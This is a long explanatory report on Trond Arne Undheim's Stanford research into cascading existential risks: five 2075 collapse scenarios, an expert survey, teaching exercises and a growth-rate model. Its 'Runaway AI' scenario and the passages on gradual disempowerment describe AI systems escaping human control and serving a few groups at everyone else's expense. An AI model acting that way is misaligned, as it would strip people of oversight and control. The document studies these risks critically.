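# Trond Arne Undheim's research on cascading and existential risks at Stanford

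## Who Undheim is and why he studies risks in combination

Trond Arne Undheim is a futurist and social scientist who studies how separate dangers to humanity might combine. As a research scholar at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), he led a project on systemic risk in the decades to 2075. He argues that human extinction or the collapse of civilisation is more likely to come from several risks that worsen one another than from any single cause. One of his leading examples is artificial intelligence combined with biotechnology. In 2023 and 2024 he supported the argument with five written scenarios, an expert survey, a quantitative model and a literature review.

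SERI began in 2020 and grew out of "Preventing Human Extinction", a Stanford undergraduate course taught by Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine who works on infectious disease, and Paul Edwards, a scholar of information and history. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) houses it. According to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors by the charity Founders Pledge, SERI aimed to build an academic field and train people for it through conferences, summer fellowships and courses. It concentrated on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, funded both SERI and Undheim's modelling.

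Undheim came to the subject from business and technology foresight. CISAC's profile, *Trond Arne Undheim*, lists a doctorate on the future of work and AI, jobs at the EU, Oracle and MIT, and a consultancy he co-founded. This background partly explains his methods, since planners in companies and governments have long used scenarios, while much of the early writing on existential risk came from philosophers. He has since left Stanford. IndustryWeek's author biography, *Trond Undheim*, lists him as a former research scholar and the current "ecosystem evangelist" at Tulip, which makes software for factories.

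### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, for example if some people survive but can never rebuild. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats existential risk as the extreme part of a wider class, catastrophic risk, which includes harms such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. A war could kill a hundred million people and still fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Undheim is interested in how the world might get from a lesser catastrophe to an existential one.

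A systemic risk arises from the links between parts of a system and can disrupt the whole system. Banking is the standard example, because one bank's failure can bring down the banks that lent to it. In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim and Ahmad (2024) also start from finance, with the Great Depression, when real output in the United States fell by nearly 30 percent amid widespread failures of banks, businesses and households.

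In the same paper, Undheim defines cascading risks briefly as "risks that amplify each other" and more fully as "connected, overlapping risks, forming cumulative, co-causal chains of events". Their damage accumulates and spreads to related systems. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) has a looser definition, which PreventionWeb's *Cascading risk* reproduces: the risk that one or more hazard events may trigger others. An earthquake that breaks a dam meets this definition. Undheim's definition requires the risks to affect each other, as when a drought weakens a government, which then mismanages the remaining water. He doesn't apply this requirement strictly. One of the cascades that he and Ahmad cite is the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, whose ash disrupted transport and supply chains, though those disruptions had no effect on the volcano.

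### From separate risks to shared causes

Undheim's argument starts from how researchers divide up the subject. In April 2023 he gave a talk at CISAC, *How Cascading Risks from Technology, Geopolitics, and Ecology Accumulate*. In its abstract he named fourteen fields and research communities with something to contribute, including financial shock modelling, global health, military strategy, disaster research and the groups that work on AI risk and biological risk. A specialist in one of these can estimate how bad a pandemic or a war would be while holding the rest of the world constant, but in reality the rest of the world would change too.

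The clearest evidence of this comes from disaster research, which uses the word "natech" for natural disasters that cause technological accidents. Undheim and Ahmad cite Hurricane Harvey, which set off industrial accidents in Texas. They also cite the fall of the Maya and of Rome, which historians explain by mixtures of causes such as drought, epidemics, corruption and war, working over decades. Disasters like Harvey show the mechanism plainly, but on a regional scale. The fall of these civilisations was closer to the scale of an existential catastrophe, but neither case ended in extinction, and a long list of contributing causes does not prove that no single one would have been enough. Undheim and Ahmad accept that cascades threatening all of humanity are on a different level from anything disaster research usually handles.

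Undheim's most distinctive claim is that even mid-range risks, which are serious but not catastrophic alone, may become systemic and so contribute to catastrophic or existential outcomes, depending on the order and magnitude of the interactions between the risks.

Order matters because each shock changes the conditions that the next one meets. A financial crisis just before a pandemic leaves hospitals short of money when they need it most, whereas one ten years after the pandemic does not. Undheim and Ahmad also consider closeness in time, because an ecosystem might recover between widely spaced shocks. Magnitude matters too. If damages merely added up, two moderate shocks would equal one larger shock, which would probably still be survivable. For the combined damage to pass the point of recovery, the first shock has to make the second sufficiently worse than it would otherwise have been.

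The abstract of the CISAC talk gives no figure for how much is enough, or for where "mid-range" begins or ends. Undheim has also made both a stronger and a weaker version of the claim. In the talk, the risks that combine are mid-range. In the concluding paper of SERI's 2023 conference proceedings, *The Emergence of a Cascading X-Risks Paradigm Steeped in Transdisciplinarity* (2023), they are "merely" catastrophic. This later version is much easier to accept, since a nuclear war during a severe pandemic would need little amplification to threaten the foundations of society. His quantitative model is also relevant mainly to the later version, because it combines scenarios that were already about extinction or collapse. The mid-range version is more original but has less support.

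If interactions decide the outcome, no single discipline can study it alone, so Undheim concludes that researchers need tools that work across fields. In the talk, he sketched a notation for recording the relationships between systemic risks and the cascading effects that link them. He wanted scientific and lay versions for any scenario model whose results the public would also read. "Natech" is a small example of such shorthand, since it names two domains and a link between them in one word. A shared notation would let an economist and an epidemiologist mark the same connection in the same way, but it would not measure that connection. A researcher could record that drought worsens conflict without knowing by how much, and the mid-range claim depends on that quantity.

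The 2023 proceedings, *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, show how far Undheim thought the field had already moved. SERI lists 21 pieces in the volume, including two by Undheim and an introduction he co-wrote with Dan Zimmer. In the concluding paper, he infers from the conference that scholars can and must begin to describe a new paradigm, one that treats risk as a constituent of society and has inequality, governance and work across disciplines as its main challenges. That is a lot to conclude from one conference. Many of the papers share an interest in cascades, but that theme is in the volume's title, and several contributors, including Jean-Pierre Dupuy on nuclear war and SERI co-director Edwards on climate change, wrote about a single hazard.

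In the same paper, Undheim writes that it is "not yet clear" how to make cascades less dangerous, and that ordinary political debate may lack the tools to deal with them. He also suspects that governing cascading risks is harder than understanding the technologies that helped to create them, though he says this observation needs validation.

In the 2024 paper, Undheim and Ahmad argue that nobody can know in advance which of many severe risks will be the one to stop, and that people who work hard on one may neglect several others. Their policy advice is therefore to spread effort over a portfolio of risks and to adopt measures that reduce several at once by acting on root causes. Distrust between great powers would be a plausible root cause, since it raises the chance of war and also hampers cooperation on pandemics and climate. But Undheim and Ahmad leave open which root causes matter most,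 so their advice is hard to turn into a budget.

### Dominoes and tipping points

Undheim and Ahmad grant that one event may look like a "trigger", a "domino" or a "tipping point", but they object strongly to these metaphors, calling them linear, mechanistic and misleading. Dominoes fall in one direction, each knocking over the next, and removing one stops the collapse. A planner who pictures a cascade this way will look for the first domino and guard it. That effort may be wasted in the cascades Undheim has in mind, because there may be no first event, only several processes that have been weakening one another for years.

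They make a similar complaint about the "black swan", Nassim Taleb's term for a rare, extreme event that people explain only afterwards. They think treating such an event as a single occurrence obscures the process that led to it. Natech accidents, for example, are generally foreseeable and so preventable. Undheim has continued to make this argument since leaving Stanford. His article for manufacturers, *Is Your Risk Register Flying Blind?* (2026), ran with a summary line criticizing threat-tracking systems that score "the trigger, not the route".

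The objection works well against dominoes but less well against tipping points. Climate scientists use that term for a threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks carry it into a new state, which is a nonlinear process. Undheim's own definition, with its "chains of events", is also somewhat like a row of dominoes. *The Causal Mechanisms of Global Polycrisis* (2023), a Cascade Institute framework for explaining how the world's crises become entangled, keeps the domino as one of three causal pathways and lists common stresses as another. That seems the better solution, because some cascades, such as the Icelandic ash cloud, do run one way, and planners need to know which kind they are facing.

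### Other accounts of how catastrophe happens

Undheim is reacting against an approach that takes hazards one at a time. Its best-known statement is *The Precipice* (2020) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, which SERI made the subject of a student reading group. Ord goes through asteroids, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, AI and other dangers in turn and estimates the probability that each will cause an existential catastrophe over the coming century. The estimates are rough, but they make it possible to compare risks and set priorities. Ord addresses interaction through a separate category of "risk factors", such as war between great powers, which raise the danger from other sources. From Undheim's point of view, however, he leaves out the possibility that several hazards could together cause extinction when none would have been fatal alone.

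Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes such a route for AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). On the decisive view, an extremely powerful AI system causes catastrophe in one huge event. On the accumulative view, smaller AI-driven disruptions build up and interact, weakening markets, democratic institutions and social trust until a modest disturbance sets off failures that spread from system to system. This is close to Undheim's mid-range claim, but Kasirzadeh explains more clearly that a small shock could do so much damage because earlier disruptions have used up the resilience that would have absorbed it. Her account covers only harms that begin with AI, while Undheim wants one that also covers war, climate and disease. Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) also work at that wider scale, studying what the global system itself contributes to the risk of catastrophe.

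In the April 2023 talk, Undheim argued that there was "still no overarching framework" made specifically for systemic risks beyond economics. He acknowledged a small literature on rare events and some work at UNDRR, which he called embryonic and very abstract.

UNDRR and the International Science Council published *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) the same year. According to a blog summary, *What could go wrong?*, the report identifies specific hazards that can escalate, including armed conflict, and adds climate change and AI as drivers that cut across the list. It also found that the escalating hazards share traits, including self-propagation, global reach, the ability to get past established responses, and the erosion of trust and cooperation. An official body was therefore already sorting hazards from many domains by a common standard, which is more than Undheim's word "embryonic"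 suggests. However, these traits describe what makes a given hazard dangerous and do not show how two hazards affect each other, in which order, or how strongly.

The polycrisis framework comes closer to what he said was missing. It explicitly covers links between crises in different systems. In this framework, a crisis occurs when a fast-moving trigger event combines with slow-moving stresses to push a system out of equilibrium. Its first version is dated 19 June 2023, eleven weeks after the talk, so Undheim's claim was defensible when he made it but needed revising by the summer.

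### Whether one cause is enough

A sceptic can accept every interaction Undheim describes and still doubt his conclusion. An engineered pathogen or a hostile superintelligent AI might kill everyone even without a drought or a bank failure. If so, it makes sense to work on those few hazards first, and a portfolio would draw money and talent away from them. A theory in which every combination of risks matters also gives a government no reason to start with any one of them. Undheim's five scenarios alone allow 26 combinations of two or more, without counting the different orders in which they could occur.

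Undheim and Ahmad concede part of this. They write that their study gives no explicit evidence that single risks such as AI or nuclear war are no cause for worry, and they do not want anyone to ignore such risks. But they argue that in most plausible scenarios the interplay between risks produces the true calamity, even where one event seems to start it. Their preference for measures that work on several risks at once does supply a rough rule for setting priorities: of two equally costly measures, the better one is the one that helps in more of the combinations.

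The rule is useful, but it does not resolve the sceptic's objection about pathogens and AI. Undheim and Ahmad built their scenarios to explore cascades, so the prominence of cascades in them is no evidence about how often a single cause would be enough. Uncertainty about which risk will strike also does not make all risks equally worth funding. An investor who cannot predict the market still puts more into some holdings than others, and weighting a portfolio of risks likewise requires estimates of the kind Ord attempted. The two approaches are easier to combine than Undheim's criticism of single-factor thinking implies. Someone who fears AI above everything else still has reason to care whether it arrives during a war, when governments would be least willing to slow down.

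## The 2075 scenarios, the expert survey and the teaching exercises

Because nobody has data on how often combined disasters destroy a global civilisation, Undheim began the Cascading Risk Study, his project at SERI, by writing five scenarios that end in or near human extinction around 2075. He then ran an online survey about the dangers in them, designed a board game and a role-play exercise on the same theme, and taught a Stanford course on systemic risk.

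### The five scenarios

Undheim wrote each scenario as a summary of about 130 words and a narrative of about 1,000 words. He made a video from each narrative. In their 2024 paper, Undheim and Ahmad reprint the summaries and add some of the dates and triggers.

In the "Growth and collapse" scenario, fusion power starts to reach the grid in 2030, and technology, finance and prosperity grow exponentially for nearly 30 years, while resources run down and nations turn on one another. Then a new energy technology causes a devastating blast, through what Undheim calls an "X factor", and the global contraction that follows ends in extinction. He originally dated the disaster to 2071, but it was moved to 2050 in the quantitative model to leave time for a possible recovery.

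In the "climate cataclysm" scenario, warming passes 2°C around 2040 and climbs towards 4°C. Half of the biodiversity of the 1850s is lost by 2050, and a global drought destroys half of all food production in 2055. Famine, extreme weather, war and disease worsen one another until only a fifth of the 2025 population remains, with a few decades left to live.

The world war scenario begins in 2055 with a regional conflict that devastates the two most powerful nations and goes nuclear. Within three months it causes financial collapse, a nuclear winter and a steep fall in population. Disinformation fuels revolutions in several countries, and global trade and institutions break down.

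In the "Runaway AI" scenario, the world's 100 leading supercomputers all have quantum processors by 2045. AI systems change abruptly around 2050, a date that already looks late, and side with the social groups that financed them. Attempts to keep AI out of key institutions fail, and by 2070 a class of human–AI cyborgs with IQs above 250 governs. AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it. In this scenario, the harm comes from AI systems that share the aims of a few people at everyone else's expense.

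The synthetic biology scenario starts with a breakthrough in the 2020s. In 2047 synthetic compounds leak from a Swiss laboratory, spread through nature in a vulnerable region, disrupt photosynthesis and contaminate drinking water. A second leak in 2067, from a Mars laboratory in Florida, speeds up the damage. The damage is hard to trace at first, and regional efforts to contain it fail.

Some of the stories illustrate Undheim's argument better than others. The climate scenario fits it best, because each harm makes the others worse. In the world war scenario, most of the damage follows from the war. In the synthetic biology scenario, one technology does nearly all the harm. This is odd, because in *Shall we play a game?*, an interview on the Redefining Society and Technology Podcast, Undheim said he didn't think people should worry about a superbug, synthetic or natural, ending the world "in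 and of itself". The summary of runaway AI describes a loss of control but no deaths, so it counts as an existential catastrophe only if humanity permanently loses its potential.

Undheim and Ahmad deliberately built each scenario around one main disruptive force and combined them only later, in the model. The five scenarios are therefore better understood as parts of possible cascades than as complete cascades.

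### Why he chose scenarios

In the same interview, Undheim said that nobody can really predict the future, but that history reveals patterns in the forces that shape it. He called scenario writing a "literary craft" because readers have to empathise with people who might exist decades from now. He looked only 50 years ahead, partly because he regards work on the next billion years as purely speculative. His stated purpose was to find ways to avoid the end of the world, not to forecast how it would come.

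This is a reasonable defence of the method. A government can use a probability to decide how much to worry about a war, but not to see that its banks, food imports and public information might all fail in the same three months. Officials can get that idea from a detailed story and then check whether they have prepared for it. The drawback is that detail makes a story more convincing, even though each added event, such as a second leak from a particular laboratory in a particular year, lowers the chance that the whole sequence will happen.

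Undheim examined the method in *In search of better methods for the longitudinal assessment of tech-derived X-risks* (2024), published in *Technology in Society*. He compared five long-running scenario programmes: those of the oil company Shell and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body; Seven Revolutions, from the Washington think tank CSIS; State of the Future, from the Millennium Project, a network of futurists; and Global Trends 2040, from the US National Intelligence Council. He interviewed people involved in the programmes and read their public material, looking at methods, time horizons, driving forces and how each programme used its scenarios.

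He found three practices worth copying: basing narratives on strong data, keeping to plausible developments and avoiding "wild cards", and planning how to engage people with the results. He also found that the programmes used inconsistent vocabulary, lacked rigour and had no theory of cascades. He was trying to supply such a theory in his own project, so the article is partly an argument for his research.

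By the article's standards, Undheim's scenarios do well on engagement and less well on plausibility. The IPCC's worst-case baseline assumes no climate policy and reaches more than 4.5°C of warming by 2100 through steps that other scientists can check. An unexplained "X factor" in a future energy technology offers no such steps and looks very much like a wild card. However, Undheim had presented the scenarios in public more than a year before the article appeared, and he may have learned some of its lessons from writing them.

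### The survey

*Stanford Cascading Risk Study*, SERI's invitation to take part, was open to anyone. SERI particularly wanted futurists, scientists, activists, technologists, economists, academics, students, executives and other practitioners, aged 20 or over. It also wanted to hear from people the risks were likely to affect. Undheim publicised the project in a February 2023 episode of his podcast, Futurized, also titled *Stanford Cascading Risk Study*.

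Respondents filled in a 20-minute online form about their background, their perception of risk, future scenarios, cascading risks, and innovation. Those who left an email address would get early access to scenarios, consideration as a podcast guest and an invitation to SERI's annual conference. They could also volunteer for a three-hour focus group and for follow-up over several years.

*Scenarios 2075* (Undheim, 2023) reports initial findings from 145 respondents, whom Undheim describes as an expert sample. SERI published it in conference proceedings that he co-edited. The respondents did not consider 2075 a relevant date for human extinction, but they were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. They worried most about technology, particularly biotechnology and AI, and above all the two combined. They wanted closer study of specific applications of AI, of bioengineering and of climate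 change. Undheim reads the answers as support for his view that mid-range risks may become systemic, though agreement among respondents can't show that such risks do.

The result for 2075 is the most informative because the survey's presentation encouraged the opposite answer. SERI posted the survey link above the videos on a page headed *Extinction Scenarios for 2075*, and the questionnaire included the five summaries. People who had just read five accounts of the world ending by 2075 still didn't expect extinction in that period. This suggests that they found the scenarios' timetable too fast, though it doesn't refute the scenarios, which Undheim never offered as forecasts. Their concern about 2225 is harder to interpret, because almost any danger seems more likely given another 150 years, and "strongly concerned" could mean a probability of 2 percent to one person and 50 percent to another.

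Priming is a bigger problem for the finding about technology. Three of the five scenarios begin with a technology, and two of those are about AI and synthetic biology. Respondents who saw these stories before answering would have had both dangers fresh in their minds. But none of the five has a disaster caused by a combination of AI and biotechnology, so the respondents didn't simply repeat a plot they had been given. Undheim could have measured the effect by showing the scenarios to a random half of the sample and comparing the two groups' answers.

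He also reports that the survey confirmed the relevance of the five "disruption factors" behind the scenarios: technology, governance, business, social dynamics and the environment. These are almost exactly the five forces listed in every episode description of the Futurized podcast. Any respondents who came from the podcast already knew these categories, and few people would call any item on so broad a list irrelevant.

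Self-selection is another problem, because people who volunteer 20 minutes to answer questions about human extinction probably take the subject more seriously than their colleagues do. The survey also used "expert" broadly, and an economics student and a virologist have very different grounds for an opinion about engineered pathogens. The survey is a useful record of what 145 interested people worried about in 2023, but it can't establish what specialists in AI or biology believed, let alone how likely the dangers are.

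### A survey with stricter entry rules

Undheim lists a "modified Delphi survey" among the project's methods. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the others responded. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a fuller example, with 272 AI experts from 37 countries and three rounds between September and November 2025.

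Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as one at an AI laboratory or a government agency, or at least three substantive research contributions on AI risk and governance. The researchers compiled a database of candidates, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and accepted self-nominations. They could track responses in the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. Overall, 214 of the 272 experts finished all three rounds.

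Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. Percentages are easier to compare and dispute than answers such as "strongly concerned". On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, they still gave all 24 at least a 5 percent chance of doing so.

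The researchers described those countermeasures in a single sentence because they feared that specific figures would anchor the answers, but Undheim gave his respondents whole stories with dates and death tolls. The Delphi study also shows why concern is a poor substitute for a severity rating. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of the 24 risks when the experts each picked their three greatest concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity. Part of the gap may exist because they rated severity only in their own fields and could pick concerns from any field. Even so, Undheim's respondents might have ranked the risks differently if he had asked for probabilities.

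Experts who meet strict entry rules aren't necessarily good forecasters. The Delphi researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records, and that worried experts may be more willing to volunteer. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but for a far worse catastrophe, with some 800 million deaths. The Delphi result also doesn't contradict Undheim's respondents on 2075, since a million deaths is far short of extinction.

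The Delphi study leaves out the question that interests Undheim most, which is how much the risks amplify each other. The researchers had the experts rate each risk separately, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not estimate the chance of several happening together. A similar panel could test his argument better by estimating the probability of, say, a catastrophic engineered pandemic by 2075, and then its probability if the world had already lost control of powerful AI systems. A much higher second figure would mean that the experts expect the risks to amplify each other, and the ratio of the two figures would measure by how much, though the estimates would still be opinions.

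### The board game and the role-play

The focus groups that SERI offered to survey respondents combined discussion with a board game. Undheim developed the game at Yegii, the consultancy he co-founded, and had it ready to show by his talk at CISAC in April 2023. He launched it on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in May and announced the launch in *End of The World 2075 Board Game* (2023), another episode of Futurized. The game begins in 2050, shortly before or during the worst turn in several of the scenarios, in a world of 25 city-states. Players try to save humanity while increasing their own power and influence.

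These aims conflict, as they can in real cascades. A government that hoards food or vaccines during a crisis may do better than its rivals but leave everyone less able to survive the next shock. Playing through such a choice could teach this more vividly than reading about it. The game would be useful as research if Undheim had recorded what players did, for example whether they cooperated more or less after a first disaster. He doesn't appear to have published any results from the focus groups, and it is unclear whether the Kickstarter campaign met its target.

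SERI's *Cascading Polycrisis Showdown 2040* was the more ambitious exercise, for which Undheim sought 25 participants. It would last seven hours, each representing a day, and participants would face runaway AI, a severe pandemic, climate collapse, a world war and a stock market crash, all within days of one another in 2040. Teams for health, logistics, the economy, the media and other functions would work in Stanford's Emergency Operations Center, with the university's director of emergency management as co-host. The organisers would hand out field rations and collect mobile phones, because the scenario assumed the network was down. Nobody could leave once the exercise had begun. SERI seems to have published only the call for participants, with no results or report that the event took place.

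An exercise like this could show how a crisis team divides its attention among five emergencies, which is a real problem in Undheim's account of cascades. But the format leaves out most of what he says about what causes cascades. Climate collapse takes much longer than a week, and the exercise begins after the decades in which governments might have reduced the risks. A single run also couldn't test his claim that the order of the shocks matters, because that would require several groups to face the same crises in different orders.

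### Teaching at Stanford

Undheim's course, The Future of Global Systemic Risk, ran as STS 156 in Stanford's programme in Science, Technology and Society. Students could also take it under Earth systems or sociology, so it brought together undergraduates from several fields, in keeping with his argument for interdisciplinary work.

The best-documented product of his teaching is a pitch session called The Opportunity of Risk. According to CISAC's *Event Recap*, students from STS 156 and a second course, Designing Regenerative Societies, pitched ten start-up ideas to four investors. Each pitch lasted five minutes. The investors judged how far each idea would reduce a significant risk, how clearly the students presented it and whether it would work as a business.

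One team proposed tracking uranium shipments on a blockchain and predicted an 80 percent fall in theft and diversion. A student proposed software to monitor AI systems in hospitals, and another group wanted to crowdsource risk analysis through an app with quizzes and a news feed. The two winners were InvasiveAI, which would use phone cameras and forecasting maps to find invasive species, and Student Taught University, a tutoring network in which students teach one another.

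In the session, students had to turn a very large subject into something they could build, which is sensible in a course that might otherwise leave them feeling helpless. It produced business ideas, not research findings, and figures such as the 80 percent were the students' own projections. The winning ideas also show why it is difficult to treat systemic risk as a business opportunity. A tutoring network may well be a good company, but its connection to global catastrophe is remote. The measures Undheim most wants, those against root causes, would benefit almost everyone, so it is hard to find a customer who will pay for them.

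## The quantitative model of cascading risks to 2075

Undheim and Taimur Ahmad, a colleague at SERI, tried to quantify how much worse two disasters are than one, which Undheim's stories and survey can't show. Their paper, *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, appeared in Frontiers in Complex Systems in March 2024. They asked how many significant hazards would have to occur together to put the world on a path towards human extinction. They use "path" to mean a steep downward spiral like those of past civilisations, which need not end with every human dead.

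They started with three hypotheses. The first was that two or more hazards would drastically increase the odds of an existential catastrophe. The second was that such a catastrophe would happen only if a great many hazards coincided. From this they derived the third, that existential catastrophes are extremely rare and perhaps inconceivable in the foreseeable future. Their null hypothesis was that the number of hazards makes no significant difference.

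### How the model works

The model is a set of growth curves. Undheim and Ahmad originally wanted more than 60 indicators but kept 19, because many of the others had poor data or overlapped. The 19 cover six dimensions: science and technology, the economy, governance, social dynamics, ecology and health. The indicators include transistors per microprocessor, military spending, global GDP, trade as a share of GDP, carbon dioxide concentration and adult obesity. Most have 10 to 50 years of data, and Undheim and Ahmad extended each trend to 2075.

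The model describes each trend by its compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly rate that would produce the same overall change. For global GDP since 1961, this rate is 3.5 percent. Each scenario changes the rates for a period. A "high" shock changes a rate by 50 percent, a "medium" one by 30 percent and a "low" one by up to 10 percent. Because shocks apply to the growth rate, a high negative shock cuts GDP growth from 3.5 to 1.75 percent, and the economy still grows. The model bases the course of a crisis on the Great Depression, assuming that the effects last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years.

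Some of the trends are hard to imagine continuing for half a century. The number of transistors on a chip grew by 41 percent a year between 1971 and 2019, and another 50 years at that rate would multiply it by about 29 million. Undheim and Ahmad concede that some of their growth rates look unrealistic. They adjusted the projections slightly but largely kept the rates for the sake of the modelling.

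The model treats combined disasters differently. It merges the indicators into one index per dimension, weighting the most important ones more heavily. The indices then shrink, with minimal rebound before 2075. For the "monster" scenario, in which every calamity from all five stories happens, the model also multiplies the downward impact by 1.1 to 1.3.

The paper doesn't give the rates of decline for the combined runs. The published version still has a note, presumably left over from peer review, that the link to the full curves and data was removed to preserve anonymity. The authors promise to supply the raw data, but readers can't rebuild the combined curves from the paper alone.

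### What the runs show

Almost every disaster, on its own, leaves the economy growing or recovering by 2075. In the growth and collapse scenario, GDP falls sharply in 2050 and probably recovers within 25 years, though trade takes longer because governments raise tariffs. In the climate scenario, GDP falls drastically and then recovers. In the synthetic biology scenario, GDP stays at or above its baseline because the authors assume that the industry's new markets outweigh its damage, and they disregard the long-term ecological effects. In the runaway AI scenario, GDP rises steeply.

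The exception is the world war run, in which GDP falls 80 percent below its 2025 level by 2070 and, according to the paper, barely returns to the 2025 level by 2075. By this report's calculation, that recovery would require growth of about 38 percent a year for five years, during what the paper describes as severe stagflation. The run also makes the distinction between single and combined disasters less clear, because one hazard causes 20 years of negative growth in every indicator.

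Undheim and Ahmad then combined the scenarios in three ways:

- **Runaway AI and synthetic biology.** Growth is staggering at first, but the later decline is steeper and harder to stop.
- **Climate cataclysm and runaway AI.** The economy starts shrinking in the 2030s and society eventually collapses, although AI keeps advancing until about mid-century.
- **Growth and collapse, climate cataclysm and a governance crisis.** The disasters arrive at different times after decades of progress, and the world collapses with little recovery in sight by 2075.

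In the monster scenario, recovery at some point becomes implausible on any human timescale.

These runs cover three of the ten possible pairs, and world war appears only in the monster scenario. The story for AI and synthetic biology also includes extreme weather and biodiversity collapse, so it's unclear whether those two hazards alone cause the decline.

### A worked example

The following example uses round numbers that do not come from the paper. Suppose world output is 1 in 2050 and then changes at a constant rate for 25 years.

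| Yearly change | Output in 2075 | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| +3% | 2.09 | No disaster |
| +1.5% | 1.45 | One "high" shock, which halves growth |
| −3% | 0.47 | Combined disasters, with decline imposed |
| −3.9% | 0.37 | The monster scenario, with decline 30 percent steeper |

Halving growth leaves output 31 percent lower than it would have been. Replacing slow growth with decline removes 68 percent of what remains, and the monster multiplier removes a further 21 percent. The switch from growth to decline therefore causes the largest share of the loss, and it is an assumption the authors build into the model. They note that the United States recovered sharply within a decade even from the Great Depression, but that the cascading risks in their model do "not allow for that".

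The rule for single hazards cannot produce this result, because repeated halving brings growth closer to zero but never below it. If one high shock halves growth of 3 percent, a second leaves 0.75 percent, and output still reaches 1.21 times its starting level after 25 years. If each hazard instead subtracted 1.5 percentage points, two would stop growth and three would cause a decline, so the number of hazards needed depends on how the modeller combines them.

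### Two hazards, three to five, or five to seven

This explains why the paper gives several answers to its main question. The highest, five to seven, assumes that damage adds up, so that two events do twice the harm of one. Undheim and Ahmad say severe impacts began only at that number. In the abstract, they say that with a "modest interaction effect" even three to five catastrophes put humanity on a path to extinction through economic decline alone. In the conclusion, they lower the number to two or more, which matches the combined runs, where they impose decline as soon as two scenarios coincide. They also let events affect each other exponentially, which they report changed the situation dramatically.

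The three answers refer to slightly different outcomes. "Severe impacts" could fall well short of a path to extinction, and the paper doesn't specify the level of output or population at which such a path begins. It is also unclear how the authors counted seven hazards in only five scenarios. They may have counted events within a scenario separately, such as the two laboratory leaks.

They conclude that the first hypothesis is supported, the second and the null hypothesis are not, and the third might still hold. In this reference's analysis, the model can't settle any of them. It assumes the interaction that the first hypothesis predicts. Rejecting the second means choosing the answer of two over the answer of five to seven, without evidence about which assumption is closer to reality. The third is about how often catastrophes happen, and the model contains no probabilities.

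The model also does little to support Undheim's claim that the order of shocks matters. He and Ahmad expected order to matter and predicted, for example, that new technology would do the most harm early in a sequence. But they report that the monster scenario prevents recovery regardless of the exact sequence, and they did not try to trace individual chains of events. Timing made more difference. The worst results came when several catastrophes struck in quick succession around 2050.

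### What economic growth misses

Undheim and Ahmad use changes in growth as a proxy for every kind of harm. The problem with this is clearest in the runaway AI run, where humanity loses control of its institutions but the results show an economic boom.

The same gap between output and human control is central to research on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in work and decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy that thrives by traditional measures while a growing share of its activity serves AI systems. People might keep considerable wealth but lose the ability to direct resources to their own ends. In a more extreme version, they can't afford land, energy or food in an apparently rich world. GDP would not reflect either outcome, so the model probably understates the danger from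 AI.

The model may overstate the danger from economic decline. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that financial collapse, or even an unprecedented global disaster, doesn't necessarily mean everyone dies. People live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt. Anyone arguing that extinction would follow must therefore explain why people everywhere would fail to adapt and survive.

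In the worked example, economic decline alone is far from enough to cause extinction, which would need some further cause, such as famine, disease or radiation. If output had grown by 3 percent a year from 2025 to 2050, even the steepest decline in the table would leave it in 2075 at about 77 percent of its 2025 level. The world would be much poorer than people had expected.

Those causes appear in the stories, but the model doesn't calculate how many people they would kill or how the deaths would affect output. The authors call for mortality modelling and acknowledge that no run, including the monster scenario, ends in extinction. In that scenario's story, scattered indigenous communities survive relatively unscathed.

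### Are the assumptions conservative?

Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge many of these limits. They call the model a set of if-then conditions and admit that it couldn't represent all the relevant interactions. They also note that governments had softened the historical depressions that the model's recovery is based on, and that future governments could intervene too.

They defend the model mainly by saying they expect a true simulation to show far more severe effects. Economic damage would interact with illness, unrest and ecological decline, and they included no "doomsday" factor that changes everything at once. They suggest using 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as many indicators.

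This defence is fair for the single scenarios, where the economy usually recovers from disasters far worse than the Depression, but it is less convincing for the combined ones. There the modellers rule out a rebound for decades, a pessimistic assumption that departs from the historical pattern they offer as evidence of caution. Adding more indicators would not help much if they still decided in advance that all of them decline together. The model most needs evidence about how strongly one disaster worsens another.

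Undheim and Ahmad write that, to their knowledge, nobody had credibly modelled such effects before. That may be true of combined extinction scenarios, but researchers had already estimated how global risks trigger one another. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2013) used 50 risks from a World Economic Forum report, along with experts' judgements of how likely each was and which were connected. The researchers recorded which risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012, giving 7,800 data points.

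In the model by Szymanski and colleagues, a risk can start by itself or because a connected risk is active. They chose the values that best fitted the historical record, and the model with connections matched it better than one without. Severe income disparity was the most likely to set off other risks, while cyberattacks often started by themselves but had little effect on the rest. These results are evidence that risks interact, which Undheim and Ahmad had assumed. However, the record covers thirteen years without a global collapse, so it can't show how risks interact during one.

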